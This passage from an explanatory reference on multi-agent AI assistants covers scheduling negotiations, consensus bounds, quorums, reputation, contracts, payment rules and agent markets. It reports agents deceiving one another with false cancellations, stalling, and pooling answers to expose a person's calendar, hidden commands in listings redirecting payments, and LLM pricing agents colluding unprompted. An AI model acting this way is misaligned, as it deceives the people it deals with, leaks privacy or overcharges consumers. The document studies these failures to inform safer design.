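- When a student's agent put pressure on the professor's to give up another commitment, it succeeded in three runs out of ten with GPT-5.4 alone and in one out of ten in the mixed configuration.
- When an agent falsely claimed that the other side's existing appointment had been cancelled, it succeeded in every run with GPT-5.4 alone and in two or three out of ten in the mixed configuration.

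These numbers don't establish that Opus is much safer, because the researchers refined the attacks on GPT-5.4 before reusing them on Opus. They expect that further refinement could make the attacks work better against it. Models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest principal could give its own agent false information, which the agent then passed on in good faith. Some agents noted that nobody had verified the cancellation but acted on it anyway.

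In the last experiment, five students' agents each asked about the professor's availability on a different weekday, a request that was reasonable by itself, and then pooled the answers. The professor's agent gave the professor's availability and named the professor's commitments in every run. The students' agents assembled a correct calendar for the week in 30% of runs in one configuration and 60% in the other. The remaining runs failed because of mistakes in passing on or recording the answers. The experiment also tested whether someone could get a mutual acquaintance's agent to invite a target to a gathering without revealing who was behind the invitation. This worked in one of ten runs with GPT-5.4 alone and never in the mixed configuration.

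### Seven parties, two of them faulty

Computer scientists have studied agreement among unreliable parties for decades. They call a party Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including sending different messages to different people. In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that *n* parties, of which *f* are Byzantine, can be sure of reaching agreement only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Four parties can therefore tolerate one faulty party, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. Eight friends can tolerate two.

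Three assistants can't be sure of agreeing if even one is faulty. Suppose only Ana, Ben and Cara are meeting, and Ana's assistant announces the day. To check, Ben's and Cara's assistants tell each other what they heard. Cara's hears "Tuesday" from Ana's, but Ben's reports that Ana's told it Thursday. Cara's assistant can't tell whether Ben's is lying or Ana's gave them different days. If it always trusts Ana's, it will be right when Ben's is lying. But if Ana's is the faulty one, Ben's follows the same rule and chooses Thursday while Cara's chooses Tuesday.

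Adding a fourth friend, Dan, solves the problem. Cara's assistant gets three reports of the day, from the assistants of Ana, Ben and Dan, and goes with the majority. If only Ben's assistant gives a false report, the other two reports agree. If only Ana's assistant is faulty, the other three accurately pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three reports. They then make the same choice, as long as they share a fixed fallback for when no day has a majority.

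*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains that the theorem assumes everyone can reach everyone else, messages arrive reliably and on time, and recipients know who sent each one. Exact agreement also takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages, which is three if two of the eight friends' assistants may be faulty. With digital signatures, the group can tolerate more faulty assistants. If Ana's assistant signs its announcement, Cara's can ask Ben's for the signed copy, and Ben's can't forge one that says Thursday.

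The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but language models don't necessarily follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. Each run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on a number that at least one of them had started with. The rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 and 33.3% for groups of 16.

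The test used two versions of Qwen3. The one with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Both are small models from 2025, so a builder can infer little about today's best models from these percentages. How the runs failed is more informative, because much stronger models failed the same way in Washington. The agents usually ran out of time and rarely agreed on a bad number. The success rate collapsed when one malicious agent was added to eight honest ones, although the bound allows two among nine. Even with no malicious agent in the group, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions said that malicious agents might be present.

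Ordinary software can repair this particular weakness. Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with an even smaller model and added a filter that discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before each agent sees the rest. In one set of ten runs with two malicious agents among 17, agreement rose from 10% to 100%. These malicious agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards extreme values. Anand and Pappas note that a malicious agent that proposed moderate values could evade the filter.

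The filter is also hard to apply to choosing a meeting day. In this game, any number near the middle is acceptable, but a day midway between the proposed days may not be. If half the friends propose Tuesday and half propose Thursday, the middle is Wednesday, when Ben isn't free.

Natural language causes a deeper problem because the classical procedures compare messages, which requires every honest party to read the same message the same way. Cara's assistant might read "Thursday could work" as a yes, while Dan's reads it as a maybe. The two assistants then act on different information even though nobody has lied.

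The bound also doesn't deal with parties that want different outcomes. It keeps the honest parties from reaching different decisions, but a friend who prefers Tuesday doesn't need to make them disagree. That friend's assistant can tell everyone that Thursday is impossible, and the others can compare messages to check that it told them all the same thing, but not that it was true. The stalling agent in Washington was one faulty agent among eight, well within the bound, and it still prevented most of the bookings.

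### Who speaks, how many must agree and when to stop

The simplest way to prevent crossing replies is to let one assistant lead the conversation and have the others write only when it asks them something. The Washington agents adopted this arrangement on their own when they had shared contexts and could write to only one agent at a time. But a leader can fail or cheat. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes an earlier design in which several faulty leaders in a row force the group into re-elections that use a lot of resources. Eight friends can avoid elections by agreeing on the order of succession in advance, so that Ben's assistant takes over if Ana's is silent for an hour.

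A group of assistants without a leader must decide whether to take turns or write in parallel. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) describes the tradeoff. Agents that write in parallel see only what others wrote in earlier rounds, while agents that take turns see the full history but must wait. If each reply takes ten seconds, eight replies in turn take 80 seconds instead of ten. The delay is worth accepting when one reply should affect the next, as with a counter-proposal. When assistants are only listing the times their principals are free, no answer depends on another, so they can all write at once.

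Chugh and colleagues argue that the software should settle whose turn it is before an agent starts writing a message. Discarding an out-of-turn message may be too late, because the agent may already have acted while composing it, for example by deleting an appointment. The rules must also guarantee every agent a turn eventually, or a malicious agent could keep the others from speaking.

A quorum, the number of participants whose agreement is enough, deals with stalling. For the eight friends, arithmetic fixes the number if up to two assistants may be faulty:

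- The quorum can't be more than six, or two assistants that never agree could block the meeting.
- It can't be five. Two groups of five out of eight may have only two members in common. If those two are faulty, they can confirm Tuesday to one group and Thursday to the other, and both groups will think they have a quorum.
- Two groups of six have at least four members in common, of which at least two are honest. Since an honest assistant doesn't confirm two different times for the same meeting, only one time can reach the quorum.

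In general, a quorum *q* must satisfy *q* ≤ *n* − *f* and 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1. Both conditions can hold only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, the classical bound. A quorum of six therefore prevents both split bookings and stalling.

It can also leave out someone who matters. In the 216 scheduling scenarios of *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), some participants are mandatory and others optional. A run succeeds if the time suits every mandatory participant, and a separate score records the share of all invitees who can attend. If the meeting is pointless without Ben, the friends can make him mandatory, but his assistant can then veto proposed times and stall like the one in Washington. A group should therefore keep the mandatory list short and say who may postpone the meeting.

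The assistants also need a rule for when their conversation is over. Requiring explicit confirmation of one proposal is better than stopping when their answers match. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents may agree by coincidence and then disagree again as they keep reasoning. Once a quorum has confirmed the proposal, the assistants should treat it as binding and send nothing more except a cancellation. A2A helps a little, since a completed task accepts no more messages, but an agent can still open a new task to say thank you, so the software around the model has to block that.

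Stalled negotiations also need a limit. CalBench can show agents how many turns remain, and before the last turn it instructs them not to ask open-ended questions. If the assistants reach the limit without a quorum, they should return to their principals with the best option they found.

### Collecting every preference at once

Many of these problems disappear if one assistant collects everyone's preferences before anybody proposes a time. It can't give Monday to whoever asks first, because it has all the requests before it decides. The assistants also aren't sending each other proposals that could cross in transit.

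Zou and colleagues tested this without a language model. One participant's program requests ratings from the others of how inconvenient each time would be, adds up the ratings, and announces the time with the lowest total that everyone can make. With three participants, this takes two requests, two replies and two announcements, an average of two messages per participant. The program scheduled every meeting, while language models talking freely failed to schedule between 7% and 23%.

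Its weakness is privacy, since everyone tells the participant that asks how inconvenient each time in their calendar would be. Programs that disclosed less did much worse. One that proposed times one by one and asked only for yes or no scheduled 62% to 63% of the meetings, and one that offered very few times scheduled 46% to 49%. Withholding this information can also be unfair. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own inconvenience or constraints in 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models. In the games where some appointments were harder to move than others, it had the most uneven division of the inconvenience.

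Language models can follow a similar procedure, with mixed results. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents with private calendars to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. Across four small or older models, groups that talked freely succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of cases. Keeping a structured record of free times and rejected proposals raised the success rate to 2% to 40%. Adding fixed phases, in which the agents searched broadly, proposed candidate times and then voted, raised it to 42% to 63.5%.

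That is a large improvement, but the program in CalBench never failed. It had a different task and complete information, so the gap doesn't reflect only the models' ability. Still, adding up eight lists of numbers is a job for ordinary software. The language model is more useful before that step, when it can estimate from Ben's calendar and habits how inconvenient each time would be, and afterward, when it can explain the result to him.

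### The five layers of a social harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and messages. Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a separate part of that software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

1. **Identity.** Agents have verifiable identities and sign their messages.
2. **Communication.** Agents can use group operations, such as collecting one answer from everybody or sending everybody the same message. This layer also controls whose turn it is before a model starts writing.
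3. **Personal firewalls.** The recipient's software checks the form of each incoming message. An isolated model then judges whether the sender has the authority to make the claim or request.
4. **Shared norms.** The group fixes who may speak and about what. For important tasks it adopts a formal contract that can also set the quorum, the stopping rule and who may postpone.
5. **Institutions.** Agents keep signed records of their conversations, so that someone can investigate afterwards and impose consequences, such as withdrawing an agent's access.

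Among honest agents, agreement depends mostly on the second and fourth layers. A2A provides messages between two agents, so builders who use it have to add the group operations. Because a contract is formal, engineers can check it before use, for example to make sure that one stalling agent can't block a decision forever.

The firewall is meant to block messages like the false cancellations. It should let Ben's assistant accept a cancellation of his clinic appointment only from the clinic or from Ben. Such rules are easy to write for a clinic but hard for a group of friends, where Cara may have good reason to know that Dan's train is late.

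The fifth layer addresses harm that no single agent can detect, such as the harm done when the students pooled their answers about the professor's week. The professor's agent could have reduced that harm more simply by saying whether a particular time was free without naming any commitment.

The paper reports no test of the five layers. They will slow conversations, because agents have to wait their turn and a second model has to read incoming messages. Companies would also have to agree on the contracts. Builders can start before then, since a group can adopt a leader, a quorum and a deadline by stating them in the first message.

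### The eight friends' meeting in 37 messages

Suppose Ana's assistant leads and the room is available at six different times next week. In its first message, the assistant lists the times, sets a deadline of Friday noon and a quorum of six, and names Ben's assistant as the replacement leader. It also asks the other assistants to mark each time slot as impossible, possible or preferred. The group will meet at the time the most people can make. If there is a tie, it will choose the time the most people prefer, and if there is still a tie, the earliest.

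Ben's assistant marks the times on Tuesday and Thursday as possible and the rest as impossible, and gives no reason. Seven people, including Ana and Ben, can make Thursday at six, and no other time suits more than six people. Ana's assistant proposes Thursday, and the others each check the calendar again, reserve the time and confirm. Once Ana's assistant has a quorum, it books the room and sends everyone the result.

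| Step | Messages if assistants write one to one | Messages if Ana's assistant can write to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant sends the times and rules | 7 | 1 |
| The others send it their answers privately | 7 | 7 |
| It proposes Thursday at six | 7 | 1 |
| The others confirm or object | 7 | 7 |
| It books the room and gets a confirmation | 2 | 2 |
| It sends the result with the signed confirmations | 7 | 1 |
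| **Total** | **37** | **19** |

Ben's assistant needs the final message because its own confirmation doesn't show whether enough others have confirmed. The signatures guard against a faulty leader telling Ben Tuesday and everyone else Thursday, but they don't prevent Ana's assistant from miscounting the preferences in Ana's favour. If the friends worry about that, the assistants can send their answers to the whole group, which lets everyone check the count but also shows everyone when Ben is busy.

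If too few assistants confirm, a second proposal adds 14 messages one to one, or eight with group messages. If that proposal also fails, the assistants ask their principals what to do, which limits the total to 51 messages one to one or 27 with group messages. In Washington, GPT-5.4 agents writing one to one averaged more than 230 messages for a group with two fewer people. In the group channel they averaged only 13 for a group of eight, so the rules don't always save messages. The rules are still useful because they set a maximum and make it clear when the meeting is settled.

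The quorum also makes each friend's share uncertain. Ben's assistant may spend no more than $30, his share if all eight come, but the share rises to $34.29 with seven people and $40 with six. Ana's first message therefore has to ask whether each friend would pay up to $40. Otherwise, Ben's assistant may confirm Thursday and then be unable to pay. The friend who is short of money may have to refuse. Others who could easily afford $40 might also claim they can't, or mark every time except their favourite as impossible, and no rule about turns, quorums or deadlines gives their assistants a reason to be honest.

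## Giving assistants reasons to cooperate

If Ben tells his assistant only to spend as little as possible, it might try to lower his share of the room's price by falsely claiming he can't afford more, even though he never asked it to lie. Reputation, contracts and payments can each make honesty the better choice. But reputation works only if cheats can't easily take a new name, contracts work only if someone can tell whether the parties kept them, and payment rules that reward honesty work only if people don't conspire.

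### Dealing with the same people again

In the room-sharing game from the start of this reference, Ana and Ben get 3 each if both assistants are honest and 1 each if both understate. If only one assistant understates, its principal gets 5 and the other principal gets 0. Repeating the game can make honesty the better choice, because Ben's assistant can respond to one lie from Ana's by understating in every later round.

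Suppose Ana gives the next round a weight of *d*, the round after that *d*², and so on. The weight can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round at all. If both assistants stay honest, Ana's total is:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

If her assistant understates now and both understate from then on, her total is:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. The value of *d* is well above 0.5 for friends who meet every month and well below it for Ana and a landlord she will rent from once.

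This calculation assumes that Ben's assistant always knows whom it is dealing with. Suppose instead that others recognise a cheat only with probability *q*, and that otherwise it returns under a new name and they trust it as before. Understating still gains 5 − 3 = 2 now. Recognition costs 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) today. Honesty therefore pays when:

*q* × 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ 2(1 − *d*) ÷ 2*d*

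The group needs to recognise only one cheat in nine at *d* = 0.9, but two in three at *d* = 0.6. A market of passing customers therefore needs much better identity checks than a circle of friends.

A deposit can make up for poor recognition. With *d* = 0.6 and *q* = 1/3, a cheat loses an average of 1/3 × 3 = 1 from being recognized, which is half of what it gains. Losing a deposit of 1 cancels the other half, even if the cheat then changes its name, provided that somebody can prove the cheating before the deposit is returned.

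### Reputation when an agent can start afresh

Reputation extends the threat of losing future deals to people who have never met. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that it can't do this for agents built on language models. Reputation works only if the rated party persists, its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, and a bad rating hurts it. But an agent is a bundle of model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them. Hu and colleagues describe three ways to abuse this:

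- An operator keeps a well-rated name and replaces the model or instructions behind it.
- An operator abandons a badly rated agent and starts an identical one under a new name.
- Somebody copies the behaviour of a trusted agent and uses the copy for something else.

An agent can also build a good record within hours through thousands of small honest deals, then cheat on a large one. Punishing it may not change its behavior, because its model doesn't learn from experience after training and its operator can erase its memory.

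The argument about punishment matters least for a personal assistant. If Ana's assistant cheats Ben, Ana loses future deals, and she can remember the loss. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works while they are identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents hire other agents or keep running without an owner.

Their point about replaced parts is harder to answer. Ana may have been honest for years, but Ben can't infer much from that about whether her assistant still reads calendars correctly after last night's update. Hu and colleagues would bind each name cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration and reset the agent's reputation after any change. With frequent updates, no agent would keep a reputation for long. It seems better to keep one record of honesty, which stays with the verified principal, and another of competence, which restarts with each major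 version of the assistant.

There is also some evidence that models respond to the prospect of a reputation. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models play agents that must earn credits to cover their own running costs. Each chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. When told that future partners would see these choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 gave more to others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it already valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own.

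These dispositions depend heavily on how the situation is described. Sol and GLM became much less generous when the instructions said that the test would run many times and that the score was the average number of credits earned. Generosity can also be a drawback, since an assistant that values the landlord's money as highly as Ana's is a poor choice to negotiate her rent.

Reputation has another weakness even when names are permanent. A good name brings an agent more business, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it also handles more of other people's money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects and finds conditions under which the temptation to cheat grows with reputation.

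Their model also shows how large a deposit has to be. Suppose a booking agent holds $1,000 of its customers' money. It could steal $800 and would then spend $50 setting up under a new name. Honest work earns it a $50 fee, and a deposit of *S* costs it 2% of *S* because it can't use the money elsewhere. Leaving out future business and the cost of doing the work well, honesty pays when:

50 − 0.02*S* ≥ 800 − 50 − *S*, or *S* ≥ $714

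That deposit costs the honest agent about $14 of its $50 fee. An agent that expects more business if it stays honest needs a smaller deposit, so deposits and reputation work better together than either alone.

Gatta and colleagues show that, other things being equal, cheating is more attractive to an agent that would keep part of its good record afterwards than to one that would have to start from nothing. Starting again is a punishment if newcomers have to earn trust slowly, but the slow start also hurts honest newcomers.

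Information about how assistants behave also has to spread, and an open network may have no company to collect ratings. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proposes gossip instead, in which agents tell one another how others behaved and help those who have helped others. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which gossip and the filtering of reports kept cooperation going despite incomplete and noisy information. But this kind of cooperation lasts only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit, according to a result by Nowak and Sigmund that Hu and colleagues cite. If a favour costs Ana's assistant $1 and is worth $4 to Ben, that chance must be above one in four.

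### Contracts did better than reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tools on the same models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told every model to maximise its own points. Besides repetition and reputation, they tested two tools that change the game itself.

One was a mediator, a program that acts for everyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone knows beforehand. For Ana and Ben, the plan could be to state honest values if both delegate and to understate if only one does. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing, so she delegates.

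The other was a contract that moves points between players according to what they do. Suppose anyone who understates must pay the other player 3. Ana then gets 3 by being honest, whatever Ben does. If she understates, she gets 2 when Ben is honest and 1 when he understates too.

In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects (refuses to cooperate), and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well gradually replaced those that scored badly.

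| Tool | Average score with an equal mix of models | Average score after the better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: the partner's history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation: also the history of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other player did.

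Each of these tools can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models played. With reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, the opposite of what a reputation system should encourage. The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may use reputation better, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous when others could see their record, but Perrault and Wilder did not test them on these games.

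The high score for contracts also depends on the software having tracked every move and transferred the points automatically. In Ana and Ben's case, nobody can see that Ben's assistant understated the meeting's value, because only Ben knows what it is worth to him.

### A payment rule that rewards honesty

The Clarke rule, named after the economist Edward Clarke, gives people a reason to state their true values even if nobody can check them. Everyone states what each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for the loss that their own statement causes the others.

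Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing between two days:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $6 | $3 |
| Cara | $0 | $7 | $4 |
| **Total** | **$10** | **$13** | **$7** |

Thursday wins. Without Ben, Tuesday would have won by $10 to $7, so he costs the other two $3 and pays that amount. Without Cara, Tuesday would have won by $10 to $6, so she pays $4. Ana's statement didn't change the outcome, so she pays nothing.

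Ben can't gain by lying. If Thursday wins, he pays $3 whatever value he stated. If he states only $2 to seem poor, Tuesday wins and he misses a day worth $6 to him that would have cost $3. Ana can't gain by exaggerating either. If she claims that Tuesday is worth $14, she gets it but pays $13 for something worth $10 to her.

Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994) proposed using this rule to schedule meetings automatically in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, with points in place of money. The rule suits assistants better than people, who would find it tedious to assign points to every free hour.

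The rule's greatest weakness is that participants can collude. Suppose Ben and Cara both report $20 for Thursday. Without either one's report, Thursday would still win by $20 to $10, so neither pays anything. They get their day free instead of paying $7. This would work even if Thursday were worth only $1 to each of them, and the group would then give up a Tuesday worth $10 for a Thursday worth $2. One person with two false identities could do the same, so the rule also needs the network to check identities reliably.

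The group must also give the $7 away. If the three friends share it equally, Ben gets a third of whatever Cara pays, and he can raise her charge by stating a lower amount. If he states $4 instead of $6, she pays $6 instead of $4. Thursday still wins, his own charge stays at $3, and his refund rises from $2.33 to $3. The friends could send the charges to a charity instead, but then honest scheduling costs them money every time.

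The rule also doesn't guarantee that everyone will be glad to take part. Suppose the $240 room is worth $45 to each of seven friends and $20 to the eighth, who is short of money. Together they value it at $335, so booking it makes sense, but with equal shares the eighth friend pays $30 for something worth $20 to them. Lowering that share to $16 would solve this and raise the others' shares only to $32. But if anyone can get the discount by stating a low value, everyone has a reason to state one. Among friends, it may be best to let Ana, who knows the person, grant the discount. A network of strangers would have to require proof of hardship or accept some false claims.

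Finally, the rule makes assistants reveal what their principals would pay. If the landlord's assistant sees that the friends value the room at $335, it has little reason to charge $240. A builder should therefore use a program that neither side controls to collect the figures and publish only the result and the charges.

### Paying for results and dividing the gain

Like understated values, effort is a kind of hidden information. If Ana's assistant pays a booking agent to find a room, it can't easily tell whether the agent searched thoroughly or took the first listing. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party has to make the effort and another gets most of the benefit.

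Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that the usual ways of charging for AI make the problem worse. Charging per token rewards long answers, and a flat subscription rewards the provider for using as little computing power as possible. They cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two changes. The model now decided how long to think, and the default effort was set to medium. The case shows that a provider can change how much computing an agent uses without changing the price. It doesn't prove that Anthropic put profit before quality, because companies can have good reasons for such changes, including faster answers.

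Their remedy is to pay for results. Suppose a careful search costs the booking agent $1 more than a hasty one and raises the chance of finding a good room from 60% to 90%. A flat fee gives it no reason to spend the extra dollar. A bonus of *B* for a good room raises its expected pay by 0.3*B*, so any bonus above $3.33 makes the careful search worthwhile.

Checking the result can cost more than the bonus is worth, so a contract may check only some of the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a study by Saig and colleagues in which a provider secretly chooses among three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and the user wants the best one. Answer length is a free but rough sign of which model was used. Comparing the answer with a reference answer from a more expensive model is more reliable. The best contract paid $0.03 for long answers without checking them. It checked short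 answers and paid $0.47 for those that compared well. This left the user 14% better off than the best contract that didn't use length to decide which answers to check.

The models are old, and the contract has an obvious flaw because a provider that knows long answers earn money can tell a cheap model to write more. The principle of checking further only when an easily checked first sign is unclear should remain useful longer than this particular sign. For the booking agent, the first sign could be a confirmation from the landlord, and Ana's assistant could ask for photographs if no confirmation arrives.

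When several agents do a job together, they have to divide the payment. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes how an agent could assemble a team by searching first among its direct contacts, then among their contacts, and so on. A team qualifies if it has all the necessary skills and if the payment can be divided so that every member's share covers its costs. In a simulated medical network of 40 nodes, the search found a team of three that could do all five parts of a job. The team's total cost was 4.51 and its reward was 8.25, which left 3.74 to share after costs.

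Yang and Zhu call this condition "incentive compatible", by which they mean only that nobody loses by joining. The term usually means that honesty is each member's best choice. Under their condition, a member whose work costs 1 can claim it costs 2 and keep the difference, and the condition still holds. A builder who relies on this condition should verify the costs or get competing offers.

A team still has to decide how to divide what is left over. The Shapley value, a well-known method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each member the average amount they add across every order in which the team could form. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara save on food deliveries if Ana collects the order in her car. Ana and either friend save $6 together, all three save $12, and Ben and Cara save nothing without her. Ana adds nothing if she joins first, $6 if she joins second and $12 if she joins last,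 so her average share is $6. Ben and Cara get $3 each.

This rewards Ana for being hard to replace, which most people would consider fair when she does the driving. The calculation requires a value for every possible subgroup, which means seven values for three friends and 255 for eight. It also takes those values as given, so somebody still has to make sure they are true.

### Recording what the user agreed to pay

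Before an assistant pays anyone, the seller and the bank need to know that its principal agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, documents that agreement in signed records called mandates. When Ana is present, she signs the exact purchase and price. If she wants her assistant to buy something later without her, she signs an instruction such as "a room for eight on Thursday evening, up to $240". The bank or card network also receives a record showing that an agent took part in the payment.

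The mandate shows that the assistant exceeded its authority if it books a $300 room, but if it books a dreadful one for $240, the mandate shows only that Ana allowed the price. The mandate's limits therefore matter as much as its signature. Ana's assistant should specify whatever else a seller might exploit, such as the part of town, the cancellation terms and the date the permission ends.

Other systems come from cryptocurrency. x402, which the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computing power over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Gatta and colleagues describe two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain that could work alongside it. ERC-8004 provides public registers of agents' identities, ratings and checks. ERC-8183 provides escrow. The customer pays in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator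 decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer. This would suit the booking agent's bonus, but the evaluator also needs a reason to be honest, and the escrow protects Ana very little if the landlord chooses the evaluator.

It is easier to say who supports these systems than how much people use them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) count more than 60 organisations that helped to develop AP2, including Mastercard and PayPal, in *Magentic Marketplace*. Coinbase said in December 2025 that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments. That number is a poor measure of how many people rely on x402, because one program can make thousands of tiny payments a day. The figure is also a year old. Personal assistants can also shop without any new protocol, as Comet does by using the customer's existing Amazon account.

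### When the first offer wins

Even good payment rules give sellers the wrong incentives if assistants choose badly. Bansal and colleagues, most at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study this. Some agents represented customers looking for a restaurant meal or a building contractor, and others represented the businesses. Agents could search, send and collect messages, make offers, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

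Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. The researchers compared the customers' total gain with what it would have been if every customer had bought from the cheapest suitable business.

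When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that ideal. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but most of the commercial models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items, ignoring other features. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

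The agents also strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage over later ones at 10 to 30 times. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A landlord in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by offering a better room or a lower rent.

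False claims also worked on some models. Businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may compare offers more carefully. Either way, ordinary software can remove the advantage of replying quickly. Ana's assistant can set a deadline, hold all offers until then, and give them to its model in random order. It can also discard any that fail a fixed requirement, so the model only has to compare a few suitable rooms.

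Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, consider the design of whole markets in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They classify markets among agents by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They expect that a vast market closely tied to the human economy will emerge by default, so that a crash among agents would hurt people. They would prefer markets that people deliberately design and can steer.

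One of their proposals is to give every user's agent the same budget of a special currency and let the agents bid for scarce resources. If each of the eight assistants started the year with 100 points to bid for meeting times, the friend who is short of money would have as much influence over the calendar as anyone else. But the points wouldn't help that friend pay rent, and the stronger model that got $27 more for a folding bike would probably also get more for its points. If members could sell points for cash, the poorest would have the strongest reason to sell.

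### Cooperation at other people's expense

Every tool that helps Ana and Ben cooperate can also help two landlords overcharge them. Suppose each landlord earns 3 if both charge high rents and 1 if both compete. If only one undercuts, that landlord earns 5 and the other earns 0. These payoffs match those in Ana and Ben's game, so repetition can keep rents high whenever *d* ≥ 0.5. Requiring a landlord who undercuts to pay the other can keep them high even in a single round. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such collusion is also cooperation, but at the expense of everyone outside the group.

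Pricing programs can reach such an outcome without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs settled above the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The responding cut is the same kind of punishment that keeps Ana and Ben honest.

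Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how that learning method works in *Artificial Collusion* and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One difficulty is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far more than would be practical for most real sellers. This is much less of an obstacle for language models, which are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

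Simulated markets leave out much that could break up a cartel, such as new sellers and customers who search harder. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the software had softened competition. The finding is less certain because the researchers had no list of users and had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

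Similarity between agents may add to the problem. In Perrault and Wilder's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol valued another agent's credits as highly as its own when the instructions described that agent as its continuation, as a copy of itself or as having similar goals. Two landlords' assistants might therefore compete less hard if they use the same model, though nobody has shown this for rents.

A builder can make collusion harder without giving up cooperation among the friends. Ana's assistant should collect sealed offers, so landlords can't see and respond to each other's prices, and it should invite new landlords regularly. The network can refuse to enforce contracts that make one seller pay another for cutting prices. An auditor can lower one seller's price in a test and see whether the others punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did.

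That test would miss a simpler case. If both landlords use the same company's pricing assistant, with the same data and default settings, it may recommend the same increase to both at the same time, without any strategy or punishment.

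## Keeping many assistants from making the same choice at once

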